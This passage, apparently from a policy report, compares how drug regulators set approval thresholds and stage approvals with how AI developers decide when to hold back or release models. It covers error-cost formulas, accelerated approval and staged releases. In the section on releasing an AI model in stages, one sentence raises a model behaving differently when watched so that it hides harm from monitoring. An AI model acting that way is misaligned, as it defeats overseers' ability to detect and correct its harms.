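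Anthropic also promised to delay its most capable models, if necessary, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures.

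These promises reverse the effect of uncertainty. In May 2025, Anthropic became more cautious simply because it was unsure about its own model. Under the new promises, it has no duty to wait if it is unsure about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the promises apply. With several companies so close together, clear evidence of a lead will be rare. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. But that leaves the decision to its leaders' judgment at the time, when commercial pressure to go ahead may be strongest. Developers originally set thresholds in advance to avoid this.

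## The view that the cutoff should follow from the costs of each error

A developer that sets a threshold in advance still has to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be before it acts. Decision theorists think the best cutoff depends on how much harm a false alarm and a missed danger would each do, how common dangerous models are, and how well the test separates them from safe ones. A developer that can estimate all three can calculate the cutoff.

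The standard error rates in science did not come from such a calculation. In 1925 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested taking a result seriously if chance alone would produce it less than one time in 20, a cutoff he chose for convenience. The 2.5% used in drug trials is half of Fisher's 5%, since only results in the drug's favour count. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wrote that the balance between the two errors "must be left to the investigator", but they gave no procedure for choosing it, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025).

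### Calculating the best cutoff

Suppose safe models score 0 on average and dangerous ones score d′, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A developer holds back every model above the cutoff. If it lowers the cutoff slightly, it catches a few more dangerous models but also raises a few more false alarms. It should keep going as long as the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it adds, and stop where the two are equal:

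P(dangerous) × height of the dangerous curve × cost of a missed danger = P(safe) × height of the safe curve × cost of a false alarm

Here P(dangerous) and P(safe) are the shares of dangerous and safe models, and "cost" means all the harm an error does, not only money. At a score of c, the dangerous curve is exp(c·d′ − d′²/2) times as high as the safe one. Putting this into the equation, taking logarithms and solving for c gives the best cutoff:

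**cutoff = d′/2 + [ln(P(safe)/P(dangerous)) − ln(error-cost ratio)] / d′**

If the two groups are equally common and the two errors are equally bad, both logarithms are zero and the best cutoff is halfway between the averages. The cutoff rises when dangerous models are rare and falls when missing one is especially harmful.

Without bell curves, the rule is that a developer should hold a model back when the chance that it is dangerous is more than 1 in (1 + the error-cost ratio). If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is about 1%.

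The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how bad a missed danger must be, relative to a false alarm, for a given cutoff to be best. In the earlier example of 100 new models, 10 of them dangerous, the ordinary test had a d′ of 1.5. A cutoff of 60 points is best if a missed danger is about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, a cutoff of 50 if it is about 6 times as bad, and a cutoff of 40 if it is about 28 times as bad. A developer that picks one of these cutoffs is acting as if it believed the matching ratio, even if it has never considered what the ratio should be.

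### Different standards for different diseases

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) made the best-known use of this method in drug regulation. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, they looked at drugs for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States and calculated the trial size and cutoff that would do the least expected harm to patients.

Montazerhodjat and Lo's model counts four kinds of harm. Approving a useless drug exposes everyone with the disease to its side effects, while refusing a good one leaves them all suffering from the disease. During the trial, patients who receive a useless drug suffer its side effects, and everyone waits longer for a good drug as the trial gets bigger. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that each extra patient in each half of the trial adds a delay that does 0.004% as much harm as refusing a good drug. The delay from a trial with 1,000 patients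 in each half therefore does 4% as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

They estimated harm using a large study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010, which rates health problems from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For each disease, they added the deaths to the years people lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same calculation for the side effects of medical treatment gave 0.07, which they used for every drug. Refusing a good drug for pancreatic cancer was therefore about ten times as bad, per patient, as approving a useless one.

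The wrongful-approval rate is the chance that a useless drug passes its trial, and the usual standard is 2.5%. In the journal version of the study, which has the same title, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the best rate at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The 2015 version gave single figures of 27.9% and 1.2%.

The formula for AI models nearly reproduces these results once its signs are reversed to reflect that a high score now favors approval. The pancreatic trial had 1,027 patients in each half, which gives a d′ of 2.83 for the small assumed benefit. With even odds that the drug works, the cutoff is 2.83/2 − ln(0.71/0.07)/2.83, or about 0.60, compared with the usual 1.96. Rounding in the published severities is enough to explain the difference from the 0.587 that Montazerhodjat and Lo report.

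The table shows four of the diseases studied. The last column uses the formula to calculate what the best rate would be for a trial of the usual size, which in the model is 1,345 patients in each half, enough for 90% power.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the best trial | Best wrongful-approval rate | Best rate in a trial of the usual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 18% |
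| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 15% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 11% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 4% |

The last column shows that the prostate result depends on the size of the trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo conclude that 2.5% is too lenient for prostate cancer, but by the formula this is true only if the trial is at least about a third bigger than usual. Their best trial is almost twice the usual size. A bigger trial is better at separating good drugs from useless ones, so a regulator can reduce both errors at once. In a trial of the usual size, 2.5% is stricter than the best rate for all 25 diseases on their list, including prostate cancer. For 2.5% to be the best rate in a trial of that size, approving a useless drug would have to be about three times as bad as refusing a good one, which by their measure of severity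 would mean a disease milder than any on the list.

### What the drug calculation leaves out

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs entering such a trial work. If only one in ten pancreatic drugs worked, the best wrongful-approval rate in the same trial would fall from about 28% to about 9%. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, if the chance that a drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best rate rises to 51.2%, meaning that more than half of useless drugs would be approved. The change in the odds alone would raise the rate only to about a third. The rest of the increase comes from the smaller trial that is optimal at those odds.

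Changing the standard would probably also change the odds that a drug works. As Carpenter and Ting argued, companies decide what to submit partly by what they expect the regulator to accept. Under the 27.9% standard, 1,000 drugs of which half worked would produce about 494 good approvals and 140 useless ones. If companies responded by testing many more drugs that were unlikely to work, until only one in ten did, 1,000 drugs would produce about 99 good approvals and 251 useless ones, and doctors would have little reason to trust an approval.

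Assuming the same side effects for every drug also makes the model's standard for cancer more lenient, because many cancer drugs are far more toxic than the average treatment. If side effects were three times as bad as the model assumes, the best rate for pancreatic cancer would be about 16%.

The model also overstates the harm of refusing a good drug by counting the entire burden of the patients' disease, as if the drug would have cured them. But the trial is designed to detect a benefit of only an eighth of a standard deviation, and most new drugs for deadly cancers extend life without curing anyone. If a good drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, refusing it would be about as bad as approving a useless one. The best rate in a trial of the same size would then fall from 28% to about 8%, which is still about three times the usual standard.

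The model also assumes that regulators never revisit a decision, so a useless drug stays on sale and a refused drug never gets another chance. If regulators withdrew bad drugs quickly enough to halve the harm from them, the best rate for pancreatic cancer would rise to about 36%, though the cases of practolol and clioquinol give reason to doubt that withdrawals are quick. Companies can also run a second trial of a refused drug, which reduces the harm from a wrongful refusal and so lowers the best rate.

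Finally, 2.5% only roughly describes what the FDA does. The agency has usually asked for two successful trials, which makes its standard much stricter. But UCLA Anderson Review reports that the FDA already accepts a higher risk of failure for drugs that treat seriously ill patients with no other options, though the agency struggles to explain decisions that seem to follow different rules in each case. Eteplirsen is an extreme example of the FDA accepting such a risk. The calculation therefore supports varying the standard with the disease more strongly than it supports any particular number.

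### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA has begun to allow this kind of reasoning. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft the agency issued in January, describes how companies could use Bayesian statistics to show that a drug works. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, an estimate of how likely different results are before the trial, and updates it with the trial's data. The FDA had already accepted some of these analyses. For example, in 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated gut infections, after a trial that formally included data from an earlier one.

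The draft describes three ways to decide in advance what counts as success. A company can choose a standard that keeps the usual 2.5% wrongful-approval rate. It can require a high enough probability that the drug works, given everything known about it. Or it can choose the standard that minimises expected loss, counting the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from refusing an effective one. The draft adds that this last approach might consider how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed essentially the same approach in 2015.

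A required probability also implies how bad one error is relative to the other. The draft mentions, as an illustration, a 98% probability that a drug works. A regulator that required 98% would be treating a wrongful approval as 49 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If refusing a good drug is instead ten times as bad as approving an ineffective one, as Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated for pancreatic cancer, a regulator should approve any drug with more than a 9% chance of working, though few patients would expect an approved drug to have so low a chance.

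In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, the statisticians Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcomed the FDA's draft guidance and called it "a major break from the past". Under it, the FDA would no longer insist on controlling the usual error rate when a company used real prior information. They worried that companies might choose a prior that favoured their own drug, and wanted them to state the prior clearly so reviewers could check how much it affected the result. They also noted that the draft gives less concrete advice about what should count as success.

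The FDA's draft guidance allows sceptical priors, which are one way to avoid assuming even odds. A company might use one when several similar drugs have already failed. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) goes further, arguing that default priors are wrong and that the whole trial should be designed around the value of its possible outcomes. But the guidance is non-binding. In it, the FDA mentions minimising expected loss only as one possible approach and does not say how bad either error is for any disease.

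### The same calculation for AI models

Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous and that a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The 100 is invented, but someone could arrive at it by estimating that a missed danger has a 1% chance of leading to $200 billion of damage and that a false alarm costs $20 million in delays and lost benefits. The expected cost of a missed danger would then be $2 billion, or 100 times that of a false alarm. If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000 instead, the two errors would be equally bad.

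Each cell of the next table gives the share of safe models that the best cutoff would wrongly flag, then the share of dangerous models it would miss.

| Error-cost ratio | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% and 96% | 2% and 54% | 1% and 22% |
| 10 | 35% and 27% | 17% and 15% | 7% and 6% |
| 100 | 97% and 0.2% | 58% and 1.4% | 24% and 1.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% and under 0.1% | 91% and 0.04% | 53% and 0.1% |

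At a ratio of 100 and a d′ of 1, the developer should hold back nearly every model, including 97% of the safe ones. It should release a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 1%. That chance is 10% before testing, and a weak test rarely lowers it that far. A drug trial has a d′ of about 3, and later evidence suggests that real AI tests may have a much lower one.

The developer with the better test misses a larger number of dangerous models. Out of 1,000 models, raising d′ from 1 to 2 increases the expected number of missed dangers from 0.2 to 1.4, but it cuts false alarms from about 875 to about 523. The developer with the weaker test misses so few dangers only because it holds back almost every model. Judging the tests by missed dangers alone would therefore mean choosing the worse one.

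Adding the two kinds of harm together gives a fairer comparison. If one false alarm counts as one unit of harm, releasing all 1,000 models untested would cause 10,000 units and holding them all back would cause 900. Using the best cutoff on a test with a d′ of 1 lowers the total only from 900 to 893, so the test is almost worthless. With the best cutoff, the total falls to 660 for a d′ of 2 and 325 for a d′ of 3.

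The share of dangerous models matters as much as how bad it is to miss one. If only 1% of models were dangerous, treating a miss as 100 times worse than a false alarm would roughly cancel out their rarity, and the best cutoff would be close to the midpoint between the average scores of safe and dangerous models. Even with a d′ of 3, the developer should then accept missing about 7% of the dangerous models. Two people who agree about how bad an attack would be can therefore disagree about the cutoff because one thinks dangerous models are rarer.

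The best cutoff also depends on what the developer does when a model crosses it. Suppose the ratio is 10 for halting work on the model. A filter that prevented half as much harm at a hundredth of the cost would have a ratio of 500. On the better test from the earlier example, where safe models average 40 points and dangerous ones 70, a developer should turn on the filter at about 42 points and halt work at about 55. A single cutoff would be too high for the filter, too low for the halt, or both.

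### When costs decide the matter without a test

Kaivanto, of Lancaster University, uses the same formula to compare two slogans in debates about AI. Supporters of the precautionary principle want governments to act against serious dangers before the science is certain, while supporters of the innovation principle want governments to count what society loses by blocking new technology. He argues that moderate versions of the two principles are compatible, because a regulator following either one would compare the harm from a mistaken ban with the harm from a mistaken release.

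In Kaivanto's model, each decision falls into one of three zones, depending on how bad each kind of error would be. If a missed danger is bad enough, the best cutoff is so low that almost any test result would lead to a ban, so there is no point in waiting for the result. If a mistaken ban is bad enough, the regulator should permit the product straight away. In between, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

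When tests are weak, a missed danger doesn't have to be nearly as bad, relative to a false alarm, to justify a ban. Suppose again that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a ban without further testing is justified once 99.6% of safe models would fail the test anyway, which is roughly the margin Kaivanto uses in an illustration. With a d′ of 1, a missed danger has to be about 210 times as bad as a false alarm. With a d′ of 2 it has to be about 13,000 times as bad, and with a d′ of 3 more than 2 million times. Two people who worry about the same catastrophe may therefore reach opposite conclusions about a ban because only one of them trusts the tests.

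If a test cannot tell dangerous models from safe ones at all, there is no middle zone. If 10% of models are dangerous, a regulator should ban them all when a missed danger is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and otherwise release them all. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain why debates become polarised when the public stops trusting scientists. Each side relies on its own view of how bad each error is, and no test result can change anyone's mind.

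The name of the middle zone is a little misleading, because the basic formula covers a single decision, and in that zone the best choice is to follow the test result. Waiting makes sense only if better evidence is coming and not too much harm happens before it arrives. Kaivanto therefore suggests counting the value of deciding later, with a better test, as part of the cost of releasing a product too soon. OpenAI's 25 days of further tests on Astra were worth having for this reason.

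Kaivanto insists that the costs must be finite. Anyone who treats one kind of harm as infinitely bad, as in the argument from ruin, will choose the same action whatever the test result.

He also doubts that the method can work for general-purpose models. A regulator can list the ways a medical AI product might help or hurt patients, but nobody can list everything people will do with a model that writes, programs and uses the internet. Without such a list, he argues, nobody can identify the costs of the two errors.

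Capability thresholds avoid part of this problem because each concerns one danger, such as help with making a biological weapon. The harm from missing that danger is still very uncertain, but it is at least clear which harm to estimate. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. If it halts a model, the loss includes every use the model would have had, so Kaivanto's doubt applies in full. If it only adds a filter that blocks questions about weapons, it can count the harmless questions the filter refuses, as Anthropic has done.

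### Whether made-up costs only disguise a judgment

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows the error-cost ratio for AI, so any number put into the formula is a guess. The formula would then make a political choice look like a technical result. A company that wanted to release a model could pick a ratio of 10, and a campaigner who wanted to stop it could pick 1,000. Kaivanto concedes that opposing interest groups would fight over nearly every number in his model.

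Defenders can reply that every cutoff implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors, so refusing to name one does not avoid the judgment. The 2.5% standard for drugs has implied a ratio for decades, and few people knew what it was until someone worked it out. OpenAI's decision that Astra was Critical must have implied one too. If a company publishes its ratio, outsiders can at least argue about whether it is reasonable.

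The estimate also doesn't have to be precise if the test is good. The cutoff depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so a tenfold error in the ratio moves the cutoff by 2.3/d′ standard deviations. When d′ is 1, that is 2.3 standard deviations, enough to go from holding back a third of safe models to holding back nearly all of them. When d′ is 3, it is less than 0.8. Disagreements about values therefore matter less when tests are better, so the objection applies mainly to weak tests.

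Underestimating the ratio can do more harm than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose the true ratio is 100 and d′ is 3. A developer that uses 10 does about twice as much total harm as it would with the right ratio, while one that uses 1,000 does about 1.5 times as much. In this example, a developer that is unsure of the ratio should lean towards the higher number.

Medical researchers have also tried to measure the costs by asking the people who would bear them. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which patients with heart failure chose between hypothetical devices. Some devices offered more years of life or easier movement but carried a higher risk of complications or death. From these choices, the researchers, who included FDA staff, estimated how bad each error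 would be for patients. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best wrongful-approval rate was 3.2%. For more cautious patients or riskier devices, it could be below 2.5%.

This result is much lower than 28%, and it is based on patients' stated preferences rather than a general index of disease. Device manufacturers helped pay for the study, but a figure of 3.2% would have done little to help a company that wanted a looser standard.

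Such a survey would be harder to run for AI. Patients with heart failure know what the disease is like, and they would receive both the benefits and the risks of a new device. The people who gain from the release of a dangerous model may not be the people an attack would hurt, and almost nobody has experienced that kind of harm. A survey could still ask people how long they would wait for a better model to avoid a given chance of a major attack. But it could not show how likely the attack was, which may be the most uncertain part of the ratio.

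Montazerhodjat and Lo suggested that a board of patients, possibly joined by doctors, companies and others, should estimate how much harm each error does, while FDA officials kept the final decision. They wanted to separate the two jobs so that nobody could adjust the estimates to get the decision they wanted. AI developers currently do both jobs themselves, and they have a reason to give missed dangers little weight relative to false alarms, since a missed danger may mostly harm other people.

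## The view that approval should come in stages

The calculations so far mostly assume that a regulator or developer makes one decision and can't change it later. Some drug regulators and researchers would rather decide in stages. They would let a small group use a new product on limited evidence, study the results, and then widen, restrict or end its use. Each decision would be smaller, and a wrong one would do less harm before somebody corrected it.

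The previous section's example of 1,000 AI models shows when staged approval helps. One in ten models was dangerous, and a false alarm did 1 unit of harm while a missed danger did 100. With a weak test (a d′ of 1), the best cutoff led to 893 units of harm, slightly less than the 900 from holding every model back. Suppose the developer first gives each model to a few users. During this stage, a dangerous model does 1% of the harm it would do in full release, and delaying a safe model does a tenth as much harm as a false alarm. The stage adds 190 units of harm. If it produces enough evidence to raise d′ to 3, the final decision causes 325 units, for a total of 515.

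If the developer learns nothing from the first stage, the total is 1,083, which is worse than holding everything back. If the developer learns as much as first assumed but a dangerous model does a tenth of its full harm during that stage, the total rises to 1,415. So staging helps only if the first stage is both informative and well contained. Drug regulators have had most trouble getting the information, but containment may be the harder problem for AI.

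### Selling a drug on early evidence

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, after AIDS activists demanded faster access to drugs. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease once it shows that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, this is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. A company can measure that in months, while finding out whether patients live longer can take years. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the drug to regular approval if the trial succeeds and can withdraw the drug if it fails.

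The early trials are small. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that had moved from accelerated to regular approval. The typical first trial had 143 patients, and more than two-thirds had no comparison group. But accelerated approval has brought important drugs to market about three years sooner.

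The European Union has had a similar arrangement, called conditional marketing authorisation, since 2006. A conditional authorisation expires after one year unless the company gets it renewed, whereas an American accelerated approval continues until the FDA or the company ends it.

### Adaptive licensing and the European pilot

In *Adaptive licensing* (2012), Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and his colleagues objected that drug regulators make a yes-or-no decision, and that everyone presumes an experimental treatment is safe and effective once it is approved. They proposed licensing a drug first for a small group of patients, usually those with the greatest need, and then revising the licence several times as evidence came in.

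Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015), in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, explained why approval in stages might now be possible. Regulators once had little power over a drug after approving it, so they had good reason to demand strong evidence beforehand. They have since gained more power to require studies and restrict use, and health records have made it easier to follow patients. Eichler and colleagues expected patients to face less risk overall, even though regulators would have less data at the start.

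They also argued that slow diseases are as urgent as fast ones. Each year, some patients reach the point where treatment can no longer help them. If a good drug arrives two years late, it cannot help the patients who reached that point in those two years, whether the disease kills in months or damages arteries over decades. Gieringer used the same reasoning to count the deaths from delay, and it would justify early access for far more drugs than the AIDS activists had in mind.

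The EMA tried the idea in a pilot from 2014 to 2016. Companies submitted 62 applications, and the agency chose 18 for detailed meetings. Only seven reached formal scientific advice, six of them jointly with the bodies that judge whether a drug is worth paying for, according to EMA's *Adaptive pathways*. The agency told most of the companies to develop their drugs in the usual way. It still considered the pilot useful because it brought regulators, patients and those bodies together to plan how to collect evidence.

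Prescrire's *EMA's report on adaptive pathways* (2016), by contrast, called the pilot a failure and quoted the agency's own complaint that "the majority of the plans were vague" about the purpose of collecting data from ordinary medical practice. This was a serious weakness because the approach depends on evidence gathered later. *Biomodifying the 'natural'* also reports the political objection that the European Parliament had earlier refused to widen conditional authorisation. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* describes how the organisations that pay for drugs in several countries opposed the scheme because they thought it shifted risk from companies to patients. A coalition of more than 400 cancer patient groups supported it.

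The most detailed criticism came from Davis, Lexchin and colleagues (2016), in *"Adaptive pathways" to drug authorisation*. Nearly half of the drugs that succeed in Phase II fail in Phase III, so they argued that approval after Phase II would be little better than a coin toss. That is close to the even odds Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed, but Davis and colleagues did not believe regulators could limit the damage from a mistaken approval. Doctors often prescribe drugs to patients outside the approved group, and many are slow to give up a treatment after a good trial shows it doesn't work. Confirmatory studies in Europe had taken a median of four years, and half had finished only after long delays.

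Later evidence has weakened one of the paper's examples. In 2014, the EMA gave conditional approval to bedaquiline, a drug for resistant tuberculosis, although five times as many patients had died on the drug as on a placebo in an early trial. The agency set a 2022 deadline for the results of a further trial. Later studies found that patients who took bedaquiline were less likely to die, and since 2018 the World Health Organization has recommended it as one of the main treatments for the disease. Davis and colleagues were right that the EMA took a risk on weak evidence, but refusing the drug until 2022 would have been a serious error.

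The pilot ended before regulators had authorised any of its drugs, so it cannot settle the argument. The longer record of accelerated approval in the United States is more informative.

### How often the evidence arrives

Tibau and colleagues found that by August 2024, 61% of the 166 accelerated approvals the FDA granted for cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022 had been converted to regular approval. Another 18% had been withdrawn, and about 20% were still pending. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years. These medians understate how long a decision takes because they leave out the pending cases, some of which have been open the longest.

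Conversion to regular approval does not always mean that a drug helps patients live longer or better. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a study of 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with at least five years of follow-up. About 20 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit, but the FDA had converted about 29 (63%). For some drugs, the agency had again accepted tumour shrinkage as evidence, and in one case it granted regular approval after a confirmatory trial with negative results. Edward Cliff, who presented the study, said the FDA gives up "significant leverage" at conversion because it becomes harder to get further trials finished.

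Withdrawals seemed to be getting faster, with the time from approval to withdrawal falling from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period. Part of that improvement may not be real, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years by 2024.

The FDA's own requirements also cause some of the delay. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a study of 38 drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017, found that the FDA allowed a median of 49 months for the confirmatory trials. For 61% of the drugs, all of these trials used a surrogate endpoint as their main measure. A company that met its deadline could therefore take four years to finish its trials and still not know whether its drug helped patients live longer.

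Companies have often failed to do other follow-up work. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of all the new drugs the FDA approved in 2008, most of which had not gone through accelerated approval. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 (31%) of their 85 commitments to do further studies. They had submitted another eight studies for review, leaving 51 unmet.

A company has little to gain from a trial that might end the sales of its drug. Tibau and colleagues found that the drugs with the largest benefits finished their confirmatory trials soonest, and suggested that doctors treat a long delay as a warning. Conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it was not. Companies may start trials early for the drugs they trust most, so the head start may not explain the whole difference.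 But patients are easier to recruit before they can get the drug from their own doctor.

Despite these problems, early approval has extended many patients' lives. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 accelerated approvals for cancer from 2012 to 2020, covering about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. They estimated that these patients gained about 76,000 years of life by getting the drugs early, an average of about five months each. But 17% of them received drugs that later lost their approval for that use, and more than half received drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit.

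Three of the 90 approvals, nivolumab for melanoma and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. The other 87 together added about 24,000 years of life. If the FDA had been able to identify those three in advance, a stricter programme could have avoided most of the disappointing drugs with little loss of benefit. Otherwise, approving many weak drugs may have been necessary to get the good ones early.

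Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. That is more than twice the $100,000 that Philipson and colleagues used as the value of a year of life. However, much of the money was profit for drug companies, so the figure may be better evidence about American drug prices than about when the FDA should approve a drug.

### Aducanumab

Accelerated approval attracted the most criticism over aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. After more data came in, the company reported that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020, 10 of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against relying on the positive trial as the main evidence that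 the drug worked, and the other was uncertain.

The FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2021 anyway, based on evidence that the drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. It had not asked the advisers to consider that basis for approval, and three of them resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, and the FDA gave it about nine years to complete a confirmatory trial. In the earlier trials, brain scans had shown swelling or small bleeds in about four in ten patients on the high dose, though most of those affected noticed no symptoms.

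Few patients took aducanumab. In December 2021 the EMA's expert committee recommended refusing it in Europe. In April 2022 Medicare decided to cover it only for patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, to spend the money on other drugs.

The harm was limited mostly because insurers and doctors were not convinced. The AI Now Institute calls them a "second line of defense" when drug regulators are not rigorous enough. The second stage of approval never produced an answer, so nobody knows whether aducanumab was wrongly approved. Amyloid may even have been a reasonable surrogate. In January 2023 the FDA gave accelerated approval to a similar drug, lecanemab, on the same basis. Lecanemab's large trial had already finished and found that the drug slowed decline by 27%, and the FDA gave it regular approval six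 months after the accelerated approval.

### Changes to the American rules

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before a drug receives accelerated approval, or start within a set time afterwards. The law also made it easier to remove a drug, and an FDA spokesperson said the agency could now act "more quickly" (Medical Xpress, 2024). Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows why the law was needed. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011, and its confirmatory trial failed in 2019. The manufacturer contested the withdrawal, so the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

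The FDA has since loosened its standards in other ways. In February 2026, two of its top officials announced that one main trial, instead of two, would normally be enough for approval. BioPharma Dive described the policy as building on accelerated approval, because the agency also planned to collect more data after drugs went on sale. More than half of the 49 new drugs of 2020 had already needed only one main trial, so the change was smaller than it sounded. Former FDA officials still objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Patricia Zettler, a law professor, noted in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* that critics already thought the agency relied on single trials too often.

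Under the FDA's June 2026 draft guidance, a company relying on one trial must support it with confirmatory evidence, which can include trials in a related disease, results from similar drugs, or records of how untreated patients fare. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says this could require the FDA to justify any request for a second trial. The draft would also let the agency accept a wrongful-approval rate above 2.5% when it has other reasons to expect a drug to work, but says 2.5% may be too lenient without such reasons.

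When only one in ten drugs works, as in the earlier example, about 20% of those that pass a single standard trial are ineffective. Requiring a second successful trial would cut that to less than 1%, so regulators who approve drugs after one trial need the confirmatory evidence to screen out many ineffective ones.

The draft is stricter about surrogate endpoints, with a preference for trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive whenever feasible. For treatments too specialised to have enough patients for an ordinary trial, however, the FDA has proposed relying partly on a good biological explanation of why the treatment should work. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) notes that the first study in people could then also support approval. In those cases, the first stage and the final decision would rest on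 the same few patients.

### Releasing an AI model in stages

AI developers have used staged release since at least 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text, but published only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions over the following nine months while outside researchers studied how convincing people found the text. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had built and published their own version.

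Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a more serious case. The company said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, so it gave access only to selected organisations, which could use the model to secure their own software. They had about two months to do this before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use in June with stronger safeguards.

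The first stage left much unsettled for outsiders. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. The organisations using it may have known more, but they had reasons not to publish details of flaws in their own systems.

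Developers can also add a stage before anyone outside gets access. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, which the company called an experiment. Staff could use the wait to check the model for dangerous abilities or hidden faults before using it to help design its successor. But OpenAI needed 25 days to reach a verdict on Astra, so two weeks may be too short for a difficult case. Amodei has also proposed a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when a new model is much stronger than the last.

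Each stage can answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Stage | What it can show | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limited use inside the company | What the model can do in expert hands, and whether it breaks rules during ordinary work | How outsiders would misuse it |
| Access for vetted organisations | Whether its abilities work on real systems, and how much they help defenders | Misuse, since vetted users have little reason to attack anyone |
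| General release on the company's servers | How often people try to misuse it, and how many harmless requests the safeguards block | Attacks that nobody traces to the model |
| Published weights | What people can do once they remove the safeguards | Most uses, since the developer cannot see them |

The patients who first receive a new drug usually have the same disease as those who receive it later, so their results are a fair guide to how later patients will respond. But a developer chooses the first users of a dangerous AI model because they are unlike the people it is worried about. If banks and software companies use the model for a few months without incident, that is good evidence that it does not often cause accidents, but little evidence of what a criminal would do with it.

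Releasing an AI model in stages can produce evidence about accidents much faster than a drug trial can. A drug trial will usually miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. If a model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, there is a 99% chance that the harm will occur at least once in 50,000 monitored tasks, which a popular model may complete in minutes. The developer still has to recognise the harm, and a model that behaves differently when watched could hide it.

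Staged release also gives the company a better incentive than accelerated approval does. A drug company with accelerated approval can already sell its product, so a confirmatory trial mainly threatens its income. An AI company that must produce evidence before widening access to a restricted model can't earn more from it until that work is done. It therefore has a strong reason to do the work quickly, though also a reason to interpret the results favorably.

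### Regulatory sandboxes

Governments have a similar first stage called a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while a regulator watches. For example, a hospital might test a scan-reading system on a few hundred patients, with a doctor checking every result. Britain's financial regulator opened an influential sandbox in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires member countries to provide them for AI.

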